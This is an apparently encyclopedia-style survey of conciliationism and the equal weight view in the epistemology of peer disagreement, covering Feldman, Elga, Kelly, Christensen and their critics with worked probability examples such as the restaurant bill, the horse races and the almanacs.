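# The equal weight view and conciliationism about peer disagreement

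## Disagreement between equals, and Feldman's case for suspending judgment

The epistemology of disagreement asks how people should respond when they learn that others hold different beliefs. Most of it concerns disagreements in which the other person seems equally capable and well informed. Conciliationism is the family of views on which such a disagreement often requires a substantial loss of confidence. On the strongest of these, the equal weight view, you should give the other person's opinion the same weight as your own, and may not favour your own because it is yours. Opponents defend steadfast views, on which you may often keep your confidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018), philosophers took up the question as a group only in the twenty-first century. Richard Feldman, Adam Elga and David Christensen developed the founding conciliatory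 positions.

The standard example comes from Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007). The original has five diners, two of whom do the arithmetic. A later version, which Christensen calls "Mental Math" in *Disagreement as Evidence*, has only two. Two friends have eaten out together for years. They always add a 20 per cent tip, split the bill and round each share up to the nearest dollar, and each does the sum in her head. They usually agree. When they have disagreed, they have checked with a calculator, and each has been right equally often. Tonight one gets $43 and the other $45. Neither has drunk more wine than the other, and neither seems especially tired or alert. Christensen thinks that each should now be about as confident in $45 as in $43. This is a compromise between degrees of confidence, and it gives neither friend a reason to think that the share is $44.

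Philosophers call a degree of confidence a credence and measure it from 0 to 1. Equal credence in the two answers need not mean 0.5 in each, because both friends may be wrong. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two students, Janice and Danny, know that when they disagreed over mathematics homework in the past, each was right 40 per cent of the time and both were wrong 20 per cent of the time. The next time they disagree, if Danny has nothing else to go on, he should give his own answer a credence of about 0.4. For someone who thinks of belief as all or nothing, the counterpart of lowering credence in this way is to suspend judgment, which means neither believing nor disbelieving the claim.

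The bill and the agreed tip are first-order evidence, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Religious Disagreement* defines as evidence that bears "directly" on the claim in question. The friend's answer is higher-order evidence, which is evidence about whether the first diner has judged the first-order evidence correctly. It leaves the figures on the bill unchanged but suggests that she may have made a mistake in handling them. The parties to the debate dispute how much the friend's answer should count alongside the first-order evidence.

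### Peers and the rival answers

The two diners are epistemic peers. Christensen and Lackey (2013), in *Introduction*, describe the usual understanding of peers as people who are roughly equal in their acquaintance with the relevant evidence and arguments, and in their competence at evaluating them. Feldman defines peers similarly, mentioning intelligence, reasoning powers and background information.

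Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, uses "peer" in another sense. You count a friend as your peer about a claim if you think that, should you disagree about it, the two of you would be equally likely to be mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with an example. Suppose you think that Taylor knows the basic facts about global warming as well as you do and is as likely as you are to judge correctly whether it is happening. You are also very confident that it is happening, so you expect her to agree. You think that in the unlikely event that she denied it, the probability that you would be right is above 95 per cent. Taylor is your equal in ability and information, but not your peer in Elga's sense. Elga defends his usage by pointing out that it would be odd to call someone a peer on a question while expecting her to be the mistaken one if you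 disagreed.

The definition of a peer affects what an argument about disagreement has to prove. Defining peers as people with equal talents and information leaves open how they should respond when they disagree. If they are instead defined as people equally likely to be right given a disagreement, the definition settles much of that question, and the difficulty is then deciding who counts as a peer.

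The main answers are easiest to compare using a single case from Kelly's *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2011). Two peers share evidence on which the reasonable credence in some hypothesis is 0.2. One correctly arrives at 0.2, while the other overrates the evidence and arrives at 0.8. They then tell each other their credences.

- On the equal weight view, both opinions count the same, and each person should split the difference by moving to 0.5.
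- On the extra weight view, which Elga describes in order to reject it, each may favour her own opinion because it is her own, and so move less than halfway.
- On the right-reasons view, which goes back to Kelly (2006), in *Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, the person who judged the evidence correctly may stay at 0.2, and the other should come down to join her.
- On the total evidence view, which Kelly later adopted instead, the original evidence and the two opinions all count. Both people have some reason to move, but the one who misjudged the evidence should move further.

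### Feldman's two questions

Feldman begins *Reasonable Religious Disagreements* with a course he helped teach to students of philosophy and religion. The students disagreed about God, respected one another's views, and concluded that reasonable people can disagree. Feldman wanted to know what this tolerant attitude could mean. He refuses to defend it with relativism, on which God's existence is "true for" one student and false for another. If one student believes that God exists and another denies it, one of them is wrong.

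For Feldman, two people have a reasonable disagreement when one believes a proposition, the other disbelieves it, and both are justified. They have shared their evidence when they have discussed the matter fully and held back nothing relevant. He then asks whether epistemic peers who have shared their evidence can have a reasonable disagreement, and whether either can keep his own belief while thinking that the other is reasonable too. The students' attitude requires the answer to both questions to be yes.

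Shared evidence makes the questions hard. Feldman imagines two people, Early and Late, who both hear a forecast of rain on the six o'clock news. Early goes to bed, but Late stays up and hears a revised forecast of no rain. In the morning they disagree, and both are reasonable because their evidence differs. Once Late tells Early about the second forecast, it is much harder to see how they could both reasonably continue to disagree.

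Feldman also narrows the word "reasonable" to mean supported by the evidence. Two generally sensible people can trivially disagree, since either may have an occasional lapse. A hostage may have a practical reason to believe that his captors will release him, if optimism improves his chances of survival, but that benefit is not evidence that they will. Two travellers at an unmarked fork may sensibly take different roads, though neither would be justified in believing that his road is the right one.

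### The detectives and the Uniqueness Thesis

Feldman quotes a clear statement of the opposing view from the philosopher Gideon Rosen. Rosen thought it plain that two people can study the same evidence, reach opposite conclusions and both be reasonable. Juries and courts divide in difficult cases, and palaeontologists disagree about what killed the dinosaurs, without anyone being irrational. Sophie Horowitz, in a remark that appears in *Epistemic Permissiveness and the Problem of Philosophical Disagreement*, counts it among the main benefits of this permissive position that people can "agree to disagree" and still respect each other's credentials.

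Feldman answers with the example of a detective who has strong evidence that Lefty committed a crime and equally strong evidence that Righty did. She knows that only one of them can be guilty. Feldman thinks she should suspend judgment, because the evidence against each man is also evidence in the other's favour, and so the evidence as a whole supports neither conclusion. For the same reason, he thinks two detectives with the same evidence could not reasonably reach opposite conclusions. Nor could a detective who believed Lefty guilty regard a colleague's belief in Righty's guilt as reasonable, since she could infer from her own belief that Righty is innocent. She should suspend judgment even if she studied the file on Lefty first and already believed him guilty when the file on Righty arrived.

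Feldman uses this case to support the Uniqueness Thesis, the thesis that a body of evidence justifies at most one of a set of competing propositions, and at most one attitude (belief, disbelief or suspension of judgment) toward any given proposition. If the thesis is true, two people with exactly the same evidence cannot both be justified in opposite beliefs.

One example is weak support for such a general claim. The evidence in the file is perfectly balanced, and that is when suspending judgment seems most clearly required. Someone could agree about this case and still think that a file pointing slightly towards Lefty's guilt permits either believing he is guilty or suspending judgment. Titelbaum and Kopec raise a deeper objection in *When Rational Reasoners Reason Differently*. They argue that outside special cases, such as deduction, evidence supports a hypothesis only relative to a method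 of reasoning, and that more than one method is rational. We can make this precise by representing a person's method as a function cr, which gives the credences she would have before getting any evidence. Evidence E supports hypothesis H for her if cr(H given E) is greater than cr(H). The same E may then raise the probability of H for one rational person and lower it for another with a different function.

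Feldman anticipated a version of this reply. In his example, Lefty has embezzled money from the firm and Righty is suspected of having an affair. One detective thinks the embezzlement is the better sign of guilt, and the other thinks the affair is. They have the same evidence but weigh it differently, and perhaps both weightings are reasonable. Feldman replies that the same question then arises about the weightings. If the detectives have reasons for them, they can discuss those reasons and find out which factor matters more. If they have none, he sees no ground for letting them have their weightings "for free", and they should admit that they have no good reason for their conclusions either. He treats whole worldviews in the same way. Once two people see that they start from different principles, each needs a reason to prefer his own.

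Christensen describes a case that makes this answer harder to reject. Two doctors examine the same patient. Theory A is simpler, but theory B fits the data somewhat better. One doctor cares more about simplicity and gives A a credence of 0.65, while her colleague cares more about fit and gives it 0.35. The treatment based on A is excruciating. Christensen thinks it would be wrong for the first doctor to order it while granting that the evidence supports her colleague's credence just as well as her own.

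But Feldman's demand for reasons may be too strong. Titelbaum and Kopec point out that someone who thinks several methods are rational can deny that anyone needs a reason for preferring her own. Christensen is also wary of the demand, though he is sympathetic to Uniqueness. He takes Hume to have shown that nobody can defend even ordinary inductive reasoning without assuming it, so a method can be rational even if nobody can give a neutral defence of it. Taken strictly, Feldman's principle would require us to suspend judgment about whether the sun will rise tomorrow if we met someone who expects the future to reverse past patterns.

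### Private insight and the dean on the quad

Real people never share all their evidence. A theist may have had religious experiences that she cannot pass on, and people on either side may have a strong sense that the arguments favour their own conclusion, a sense their opponents lack. Rosen held that when a moral claim still seems obvious after an encounter with someone who rejects it, the fact that it seems obvious is itself a reason to keep believing it.

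Feldman replies with an example. Two people with equally good vision, each of whom knows the other to be honest, stand at a window overlooking a university quad. One seems to see the dean standing in the middle of it, and the other sees nobody there. Both have reasonable beliefs until they speak. Afterward, each knows that something has gone wrong with one of them but has no idea which. Feldman thinks that both should suspend judgment. Each still has private evidence, a visual experience that the other lacks, but it does not help either of them. Anyone who kept their original belief would be believing it because, "gosh darn it, my insight supports P".

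This verdict rests on the principle that "evidence of evidence is evidence". More exactly, evidence that there is evidence for a claim also supports that claim. Feldman illustrates this by changing the detective example. This time one detective has only the file on Lefty and the other only the file on Righty, and each justifiably believes that her own suspect is guilty. Then each learns that the other has an equally strong file, which she has not read. Each should now suspend judgment, since otherwise she would favour one of two equally good bodies of evidence because she had it first.

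A remaining defence holds that both sides are reasonable but neither can see that the other is. On this view, the theist is justified in concluding that atheists suffer from a kind of blindness about religion, and the atheist is justified in concluding that theists believe out of psychological need. Feldman answers that a belief about who has the defect needs evidence, like any other belief. If there is such evidence, the two can discuss it, and it will support the same conclusion for both of them. If there is none, neither has a basis for preferring his own view.

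### From no reasonable disagreement to suspension

Even if peers who have shared their evidence cannot both be reasonable, it does not follow that both should suspend judgment. The evidence may support one side, in which case the person on that side is right to keep their view. Feldman calls this the hard line and accepts it for some disputes. For example, someone who studies the evidence and concludes that astrology is true has made a mistake, and a person who disagrees with him need not change their mind.

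For harder questions, Feldman asks the theist to consider the propositions that God exists and that the shared evidence supports God's existence. The theist accepts both and the atheist rejects both. After their discussion, the evidence includes the fact that a peer has assessed the arguments differently. Feldman sees no reason why either should be better justified than the other about what the arguments support, so both should suspend judgment about that. A person who suspends judgment about whether his evidence supports a claim can hardly go on believing the claim on that evidence, so both should also suspend judgment about whether God exists.

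Feldman recommends suspending judgment only in "some range of hard cases", and admits that he cannot say with complete clarity what separates them from disputes over astrology. He suggests that in the hard cases the evidence was modest to begin with. This gap is serious because people who feel sure of their view can always treat their opponents like astrologers. Christensen's Independence principle is an attempt to close the gap by requiring you to assess a dissenter without relying on your own reasoning about the disputed claim. Feldman also applies his argument to his own atheism, conceding that to defend it he would need a justified account of why religious people are mistaken, and that he has only speculation.

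Feldman's denial that two people with identical evidence can both be justified in opposite beliefs depends on the Uniqueness Thesis, but his argument from the cases of the dean and the separate files does not. In those cases the parties start with different evidence and, as Feldman grants, reasonable beliefs. They should suspend judgment because each learns that the other has equally good evidence, and neither has any reason to think the other's evidence is the faulty one. This argument requires only that balanced evidence calls for suspending judgment, which a critic of Uniqueness can accept.

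Part of the argument about the theist and the atheist fails if the same evidence could reasonably lead to either conclusion, because the atheist's dissent would no longer show that somebody had misjudged it. But one of the two would still have a false belief, and the theist would still need some reason to think it wasn't him. Christensen similarly asks why the first doctor should expect to be the accurate one now if the colleague's way of weighing evidence is generally as accurate. He adds that even if rationality allows a range of opinions, a wide enough gap between two people suggests that at least one is outside that range. Elga also says that his formula, which starts from how likely you thought each of you was to be right before you worked through the issue, presupposes no view about Uniqueness.

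Kelly thinks that conciliationists cannot avoid Uniqueness so easily. He imagines two people with the same evidence, one with a credence of 0.7 and the other with one slightly lower. Both credences are perfectly reasonable, and both people have known this all along. It is hard to see why either should change their credence when they meet. A defender of equal weight who thinks they should would need to say that the case is impossible, which amounts to asserting Uniqueness. Christensen's replies are strongest when opinions are far apart, so they do little to answer this case of small disagreement.

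### Why three attitudes are too few

Feldman's scheme gives a clear result when one peer believes a claim and the other disbelieves it, because suspension lies between them. Kelly points out that when an atheist disagrees with an agnostic, the agnostic has already suspended judgment. If the atheist suspends too, he gives up his view entirely while the agnostic gives up nothing, and there is no attitude halfway between disbelief and suspension for them to share. The difficulty disappears with credences, since an agnostic whose credence in God's existence is 0.5 and an atheist whose credence is 0.1 can meet at 0.3.

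The number of peers on each side causes a similar problem. Suppose two peers are theists and a third is an atheist. If all three suspend judgment, the atheist's opinion counts for as much as the other two combined, but if all three become theists, it counts for too little. If the theists instead have a credence of 0.9 in theism and the atheist 0.1, a plain average is about 0.63, which favors theism but still reflects the atheist's dissent. This is why later writers on equal weight mostly work with credences. Using credences creates a problem for anyone who also relies on Uniqueness, which Kelly finds most plausible for all-or-nothing belief and less plausible as the scale becomes finer. Applied to credences, Uniqueness implies that if 0.7 is the rational response to some evidence, a person who arrives at 0.69 has made a mistake.

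## Elga's equal weight view and the bootstrapping argument

Adam Elga states the equal weight view in terms of probabilities, so he avoids the trouble Feldman has with three attitudes. Elga asks how much an adviser's opinion should change yours once you have rated her as a judge. He does not try to say how to rate her, because he thinks that rating dentists, weather forecasters and gossipy neighbours is as large a task as saying when evidence supports a hypothesis.

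### The formula

Suppose you learn that someone disagrees with you. According to Elga, your probability that you are right should now equal your prior conditional probability of being right in such a disagreement:

P(I am right, now) = P_prior(I am right, given that we disagree in circumstances C)

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing assuming that another is true. The formula gives 0.5 if you count the other person as a peer in Elga's sense, the claim is either true or false, and nothing unusual happens.

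The circumstances matter because you may learn something relevant while you are both working. Suppose you know that your friend, unlike you, reasons poorly in very hot weather. Before you began, you were 80 per cent confident that if the two of you disagreed in such weather, she would be mistaken. If the weather then turns very hot and you disagree, you should be 80 per cent confident that she is mistaken, even though you regard her as your equal in general. The formula also covers people you rate above or below yourself, so equal weight for peers is a special case.

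Elga uses "prior" to mean what you think when you set aside your own reasoning about the issue and what you know of your friend's. It can't mean what you thought before you considered the issue, because you may have made up your mind years before you met her. He compares this to judging how trustworthy Jennifer Lopez is when you have met her and also read about her in the tabloids. You can set aside what the tabloids say, and the resulting judgment need not match any opinion you held in the past.

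The equal weight view also requires you to describe the circumstances coarsely. If you and a friend disagree about a multiplication, you may consider how much coffee each of you has drunk, how much scratch paper you had, how sure each of you felt, and how absurd each finds the other's answer. If your friend often forgets to carry 1s, you may also consider that the problem involves carrying many of them. But you may not include the steps by which you reached your answer. To judge how likely those exact steps were to lead you to the right answer, you would have to work through the problem again, and the judgment would no longer be prior to your reasoning. In *A Vindication of the Equal-Weight View*, Bogardus (2009) puts the point in terms of evidence, saying that you update on only part of what you know and leave out the content of the two assessments. Without this restriction, the formula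 would only require you to update on all your new information, which steadfast philosophers also accept.

Wilson (2009), in *Disagreement, Equal Weight and Commutativity*, objects that the formula contains no equal weighting. Someone who already thinks she would be right in any disagreement with a certain person can follow it perfectly and never change her view. Wilson is right, because the equality comes from Elga's definition of a peer. The formula only requires you to keep your prior rating of the other person once they disagree with you, and the bootstrapping argument is meant to show why you should.

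### The horse races

You and a friend you consider a peer watch a race between Horse A and Horse B. You become confident that A won, and she becomes equally confident that B did. Suppose you could reasonably be 70 per cent confident that you are right. You would then have some evidence that you judged this race correctly and she didn't, and so that you are the better judge. Elga finds this absurd, because all you have learned is that your friend disagrees with you.

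The absurdity is plainer over a long series of races. Suppose you and your friend disagree about 100 races, and you are 70 per cent confident of being right in each. You expect to have been right 70 times and your friend 30 times. If you treat the races as independent, the probability that you were right in more than half of them is above 99.9 per cent. You are now almost certain that you have the better record, without having learned any of the results. Your friend could reason the same way and become just as certain that the better record is hers.

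The figure of 99.9 per cent depends on treating the races as independent. If you thought the same one of you must be right every time, and were 70 per cent sure it was you, you would still be 70 per cent sure after a hundred disagreements. But the objection holds even without the long series, because the first disagreement would already have raised your confidence in yourself from 50 to 70 per cent.

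Elga extends the argument from races to claims that two people judge on the same evidence. He also holds that it makes no difference who has in fact judged better. Even if you have been right far more often, comparing your verdicts with your friend's gives you no evidence of that. The same reasoning rules out giving a peer more weight than yourself, since you could then conclude that you are the worse judge just by comparing verdicts.

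The argument takes its name from an objection to reliabilism, the theory that a reliable method can give you knowledge even if you do not know that the method is reliable. On this theory, if your colour vision is reliable, you can look at a red wall and know that it is red. You can also notice that it looked red to you, and conclude that your vision worked this time. After doing this with enough walls, you could conclude that your vision is reliable, even though you had checked it only against itself. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and most regard it as illegitimate. Elga's opponent does something similar when she uses her own verdicts to judge whether she or her friend has been right more often.

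### The stranger in the seminar

Kelly agrees that the two spectators should suspend judgment about a single race, but for a different reason. Each has visual evidence that the other lacks, and once they have told each other what they saw, their total evidence favours neither horse. His total evidence view therefore gives the same verdict as equal weight. The case is different when two people have read the same documents and one has misread them, because the documents may still favour one side.

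He also denies that the bootstrapping argument applies to his view. He accepts that it refutes the extra weight view, on which everyone may favour her own opinion simply because it is hers. But he never said that you should have a fixed level of confidence, such as 70 per cent, that you are right whenever a peer disagrees. On his view, you should sometimes think the mistake is more likely yours, if the evidence supports that.

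Kelly then argues that Elga makes it too hard to learn that someone is not your peer. A fellow student might strike you as perfectly sensible at the first meeting of a seminar. In later weeks you often disagree, and his arguments and replies to objections seem weak to you. By the end of term you no longer count him as a peer, only because of how he handled the questions on which you disagreed. Kelly thinks this can be reasonable if the student's replies really were weak, but not if you were too dogmatic to see their merits. Kelly admits that the two situations may feel the same to you.

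The dispute is about whether someone who has read the evidence correctly is better placed to know it than someone who has misread it. Kelly thinks she usually is. If she holds a belief because she recognises that the evidence supports it, she is justified in thinking that it does, and her opponent has not recognised this. But the seminar also differs from the horse races in that you hear the student's arguments week after week, whereas the spectators compare only their verdicts, and this makes the seminar more persuasive.

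Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, agrees that you may lower your opinion of the student, and tries to show that a conciliationist can say so. In his version, you and a stranger in a meteorology seminar disagree about one claim, and then about two dozen more that are largely unrelated. You believe that most people in the field are about as reliable as you but that a very few are hopeless, and you are extremely confident that you are not one of the hopeless ones. After one disagreement you should become much less sure of your view, but after two dozen it is very unlikely that both of you are reliable, and you have more reason to suspect the stranger than yourself.

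He models this by supposing that everyone owns a different almanac. Of these, 99 per cent are 98 per cent accurate, and the other 1 per cent, from a publisher that does no research, are only 1 per cent accurate. You know that yours is good, but you know nothing special about the stranger's. If each claim is either true or false and the almanacs err independently, the results are easy to work out.

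An almanac picked at random gets a claim right with probability 0.99 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.9703. When yours and the stranger's disagree, exactly one of them is right:

- yours right and the stranger's wrong: 0.98 × 0.0297 = 0.0291
- yours wrong and the stranger's right: 0.02 × 0.9703 = 0.0194

The probability that yours is right is therefore 0.0291 / (0.0291 + 0.0194), or about 0.60, so this one disagreement lowers your confidence from 98 per cent to about 60 per cent.

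Now suppose the two almanacs disagree on seventeen claims in a row. Two good almanacs disagree on any one claim with probability 0.0392, so the probability that they disagree on all seventeen is roughly one in a trillion trillion. For a good almanac and a bad one, the probability is 0.97 for each claim and 0.60 for all seventeen. You can therefore be practically certain that the stranger has a bad almanac, and your confidence in your own almanac's first claim returns to above 99 per cent. On these figures, three disagreements would be enough to restore that confidence.

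At 60 per cent, the owner of the good almanac does not quite treat the stranger's as a peer. But Christensen notes that a slightly less accurate almanac would make the two equally likely to be right after one disagreement. An accuracy of about 97 per cent does this, and seventeen disagreements still bring your confidence back above 99 per cent. So you can give someone exactly equal weight on a single claim but not after a run of disagreements, without relying on your own answers. Elga's formula allows this, because the number of disagreements is one of the circumstances. He also limited his claim that disagreements are no evidence of superiority to cases "without some antecedent reason to think that you are a better evaluator".

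The model also deals with Kelly's puzzle about order. Suppose you agree with a friend about many moral questions and disagree about many others. If you discover the disagreements first, you never come to count her as a peer. If you discover the agreements first, you do count her as a peer, and a ban on bootstrapping would then seem to forbid you to change your mind about her. Yet you end up knowing the same things either way. Someone who reasons like the almanac owner would consider all the agreements and disagreements together, so their order would not matter.

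This result depends on your being surer of your own almanac than of the stranger's. If you knew only that 1 per cent of almanacs are bad, you could infer from seventeen disagreements that one of the two was bad, but not which. Christensen thinks that people are often entitled to be surer of themselves in the same way, though a hopeless meteorologist would presumably feel just as sure. The model also doesn't give Kelly all he wants. It lets you demote a stranger who might be hopeless, whether or not your own opinions were correct, but it does little to justify demoting an old friend whose competence is well established and who is only a somewhat worse judge than you thought.

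### Enoch and the first-person standpoint

Enoch (2010), in *Not Just a Truthometer*, argues that you cannot treat yourself as a "truthometer", an instrument with a certain probability of giving the right reading. To believe that someone is your peer you need evidence, such as her track record, which includes your present disagreement. When you assess that record, you compare her belief that not-p with p itself, rather than with your belief that p, as an onlooker would. You may therefore count the disagreement as her mistake. This begs the question against her, but Enoch thinks it harmless, because all deliberation has to start from what one already believes.

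He thinks you should become less confident of the disputed claim and of both your own reliability and your peer's, but you may lower your estimate of her reliability more than your estimate of your own. He admits that this permits some bootstrapping, but he believes the alternative is worse, because if we could trust our faculties only as far as their track record warranted, we would soon be sceptics about everything.

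Justin (2025), in *More Hope for Conciliationism*, objects that Elga counts the same disagreement twice. Justin holds that you can take the disagreement as a sign that you may have erred, which is a reason to lower your confidence in the claim, or as your peer's mistake, which is a reason to think less of her, but not as both. But it can be both in the almanac example, where one disagreement lowers your confidence in your almanac's claim from 98 to 60 per cent and raises the probability that the stranger's almanac is a bad one from 1 to 20 per cent. Both changes follow from a single calculation that uses the disagreement once.

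The weak point in Enoch's position is that it lowers your trust in your peer more than your trust in yourself. The almanac owner can justify such a difference by what she knows about the publishers. Enoch justifies it by the fact that you must reason from your own beliefs. But your friend must also reason from hers, so this gives neither of you any reason to expect that the other made the mistake. Justin also has a better reply to scepticism, taken from the philosopher Gurpreet Rattan. You can trust your faculties while knowing that they sometimes fail, and still treat a peer's dissent as evidence that they have failed this time. If so, refusing to bootstrap does not commit you to doubting everything.

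### Why equal weight is not splitting the difference

Kelly and many others take the equal weight view to require peers to move to the midpoint between their credences. In Christensen's counterexample, he arrives at a credence of 0.92 in some claim, after starting slightly higher and adjusting down because he knows he makes mistakes. A peer who has reasoned in much the same way arrives at 0.91. Learning this should reassure him that he hasn't made a mistake, so he should probably raise his credence above 0.92, and she should raise hers too. Averaging would instead move them both to 0.915, making him less confident because a peer almost entirely agrees with him.

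If the claim had started at even odds and the two opinions were independent evidence of its truth, the combined credence would be 0.92 × 0.91 / (0.92 × 0.91 + 0.08 × 0.09), or about 0.99. Shared evidence may mislead both peers, so the right figure is lower, but it need not fall between 0.91 and 0.92. Elkin and Wheeler, in *Resolving Peer Disagreements Through Imprecise Probabilities*, hold that a resolution should never fall outside the range of the peers' opinions. That makes sense for a compromise between two parties, but less so if each opinion is evidence about whether the other person reasoned well.

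Another defect of averaging is that if you meet your peers one at a time, your final credence depends on the order in which you meet them. Suppose you start at 0.2, move to 0.5 after meeting a peer at 0.8, and then move to 0.55 after meeting one at 0.6. If you had met them in the reverse order, you would have moved to 0.4 and then to 0.6. Gardiner, in *The Commutativity of Evidence*, objects that the order in which you receive evidence should not affect what it supports. The order matters here because the last peer's opinion counts for half of your final credence, while your original opinion and the first peer's count for a quarter each. You could avoid this by remembering all three original opinions and averaging them, which gives about 0.53 in either order.

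Keeping a list does not help when other evidence also arrives. Wilson imagines two peers who know that a coin is either fair or certain to land heads. One has a credence of 0.8 that it always lands heads, and the other has 0.2. They see it land heads once. If they average before the toss, they both move to 0.5 and then update to about 0.67. If they update first, they reach about 0.89 and 0.33, which average to 0.61. When learning of the disagreement is itself evidence for the disputed claim, the two steps happen at once, and the rule gives no definite answer.

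Jehle and Fitelson (2009), in *What Is the "Equal Weight View"?*, show that averaging can overturn something both peers agree on. Their example uses two abstract propositions, which we can read as "it will be windy tomorrow" and "it will rain tomorrow."

| | First peer | Second peer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind and rain | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.325 |
| Wind, no rain | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.225 |
| Rain, no wind | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.225 |
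| Neither | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.225 |

The first peer gives rain a probability of 0.40, but only 0.33 if it is windy. The second gives it 0.70, and 0.69 if it is windy. Both therefore think wind makes rain less likely. After averaging their credences, they give rain a probability of 0.55, and 0.59 if it is windy, so both now think wind makes rain more likely, although neither has learned anything about the weather. The order of averaging and learning matters here too. If the peers learn that it is windy before they average their credences in rain, they arrive at 0.51 instead of 0.59.

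Jehle and Fitelson look for a rule that stays close to the midpoint without these faults. They find several, but in this example any such rule must allow credences more than 1/16 away from the midpoint, and in some others more than 0.1. No such rule can always make the peers both agree exactly and move equally far, so its defender must choose between the two. These results count against averaging as a general rule, but not against Elga's formula, which doesn't involve a midpoint. However, Elga gives no general method for calculating the credence his formula requires.

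Mulligan (2026), in *The Rational Response to Excessive Confidence*, offers a Bayesian method, which he argues can also handle several peers, differences in competence and opinions that influence one another. He mainly criticises how existing conciliatory rules treat people who are sure, or almost sure, that they are right. If your credence in a claim is 0.2 and your peer is certain of it, averaging gives 0.6, and the result could never be below 0.5, however well founded your own opinion. A Bayesian would ask how often she is right when she is certain. Suppose that people like her are right 70 per cent of the time when they say they are certain, whether the claim is true or false. Your new credence should then be 0.2 × 0.7 / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3), or about 0.37.

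In *Conciliatory Views on Peer Disagreement and the Order of Evidence Acquisition*, Weber (2021) doubts that any such method can succeed, because he thinks ordinary Bayesian updating cannot represent the change of belief that a peer's dissent calls for. The calculation with the overconfident peer does leave out one effect of her dissent. It starts from your own 0.2 and treats only her opinion as fallible, but her dissent is also a reason to doubt the reasoning that produced the 0.2. To give her equal weight, a Bayesian must treat both opinions as fallible reports and estimate how reliable each is without assuming that his own reasoning about the claim was sound.

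## Christensen's Independence principle and the objection from easy cases

Elga's formula already requires me to set aside my reasoning about a disputed issue when I judge who is likely to be right. Christensen turns this requirement into a separate principle, which he calls Independence. When I judge the "epistemic credentials" of someone's belief about P to decide how or whether to change my own, I must set aside "the reasoning behind my initial belief". He thinks conciliatory and steadfast philosophers disagree mainly about whether to accept Independence.

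Christensen wants to block a particular way of dismissing disagreement. Someone who believes P might argue that P is true, that her opponent denies P, and that he must therefore be wrong this time, however reliable he usually is. This begs the question, because his dissent is a reason to doubt the reasoning that led her to P. If this kind of argument were legitimate, a layman could use it to dismiss any number of people he regards as experts.

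Independence rules out relying on the steps of your reasoning as well as on its conclusion. In the restaurant case, you could not dismiss your friend's $45 on the ground that the share came to less than $43 before rounding. But you may still rely on beliefs that the disagreement gives you no reason to doubt. In *Disagreement and Public Controversy*, Christensen imagines a contest for young musicians at which he thinks Kirsten played better than Aksel. The man beside him, who turns out to be Aksel's father, thinks Aksel played better. Christensen may discount the man's opinion because parents overrate their children. He could be wrong about parents, but a dispute about two performances gives him no reason to think so.

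It is hard to say how much counts as "the reasoning behind" a belief. If it included everything that indirectly supports P, you would have nothing left to assess your friend with. Christensen tentatively suggests setting aside only the steps in dispute. If your friend accepts your figure before rounding and still insists on $45, you may use that figure against her. He admits that this suggestion does not make clear what to do when you do not know which step she rejects.

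### From Independence to revision

Independence governs how you assess a dissenter, and leaves open what you should do with the assessment. To get a conciliatory view, Christensen has to add a rule about revising beliefs. He compares two:

- You must move towards the other person's view unless your independent assessment gives you good reason to think that you are better informed or more likely to have reasoned correctly.
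- You must move towards her view to the extent that your independent assessment gives you good reason to think that she is as well informed as you and as likely to have reasoned correctly.

These rules give different results when you know little about the other person. Under the first, your ignorance counts in her favour and you must revise your belief, whereas under the second you must revise only if you have positive reasons to respect her opinion. Christensen prefers the second, partly because the first would require you to revise nearly all your beliefs if you met someone who disputed them.

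In Christensen's fuller version of the rule, you estimate how likely the other person is to be sincere, how well informed she is, and how likely she is to have reasoned correctly, and you consider how good your reasons for these estimates are. Suppose you have very strong reasons to think that she is sincere and your equal in the other respects, and she is as confident that P is false as you are that it is true. The rule then says you should stop being much more confident of P than of its denial. A steadfast philosopher could in principle accept Independence and reject this rule, but would then have to say that you can keep your confidence while admitting that, as far as you can tell without begging the question, the other person is just as likely to be right.

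### Easy cases

In some disagreements, it seems obvious that you should hardly change your view. Elga discusses a modest dinner at which you calculate each share as $28 and your friend says $280. In a case that Christensen calls "Careful Checking", you work out your share on paper, check it, and then repeat the sum several ways on a reliable calculator, getting $43 every time. Your friend, who seems to have been just as careful, announces $45. In an example that Justin adapts from Kelly, Rory mentions an article she has read about the Black Death to her colleague Max, whose general knowledge of history she considers as good as her own. Max, who seems perfectly sober, replies that the Black Death never happened.

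In these cases, the natural reason to dismiss the other person is the strength of your own evidence, but Independence seems to forbid you to use it. Ernest Sosa, whom Christensen quotes, says of a similar case that he has no independent reason to think less of his opponent: "Only based on our disagreement can I now demote him." In *A justificationist view of disagreement's epistemic significance*, Lackey (2008) builds a general theory around such cases. She holds that the force of a disagreement depends on how confident you were justified in being and on what you know about your own situation.

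Elga replies that you can take account of how absurd you find the other answer. Before doing the sum, you may think that you and your friend are equally likely to be right if you disagree, but that you are much more likely to be right if you disagree and her answer strikes you as absurd. Under his formula, you use the second estimate when she says $280, so you may keep your answer. This seems reasonable if your sense of absurdity is a good guide to error, as it usually is with restaurant bills.

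But your friend may find your answer just as insane. Elga accepts that if you think the two of you are equally likely to be right in that situation, you should give her answer equal weight. Bogardus, in *A Vindication of the Equal-Weight View*, finds this very implausible. He imagines that a neuroscientist has connected your brain to a peer's so that you both have the same sensations, and that the peer has proved as good as you at describing them. You feel excruciating pain, but the peer says that you feel none. Bogardus thinks that no facts about the peer's track record should make you doubt the pain. He explains that you "just see" that some things are true, without relying on a report from your faculties. You can then infer that the peer lacks your evidence, does not really disagree, or is malfunctioning. This may save the equal weight view, but it is hard to reconcile with Independence,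 because you "just see" the answer to the disputed question.

### What you know about yourself

Christensen's reply begins by considering what could have caused the disagreement. When both of you have checked the sum so carefully, an ordinary slip is a very unlikely explanation, since one of you would have had to get the same wrong answer by several methods. The explanation is probably something odder, such as that one of you is joking, lying, drunk, having a psychotic episode, or checking without paying attention. You can rule out many of these in your own case, because you know that you are sincere, were paying attention, and do not remember taking any drugs. You cannot be nearly as sure of these things about your friend. Lackey calls what you know about yourself "personal information", and Christensen widens the term to cover your knowledge that you are being sincere.

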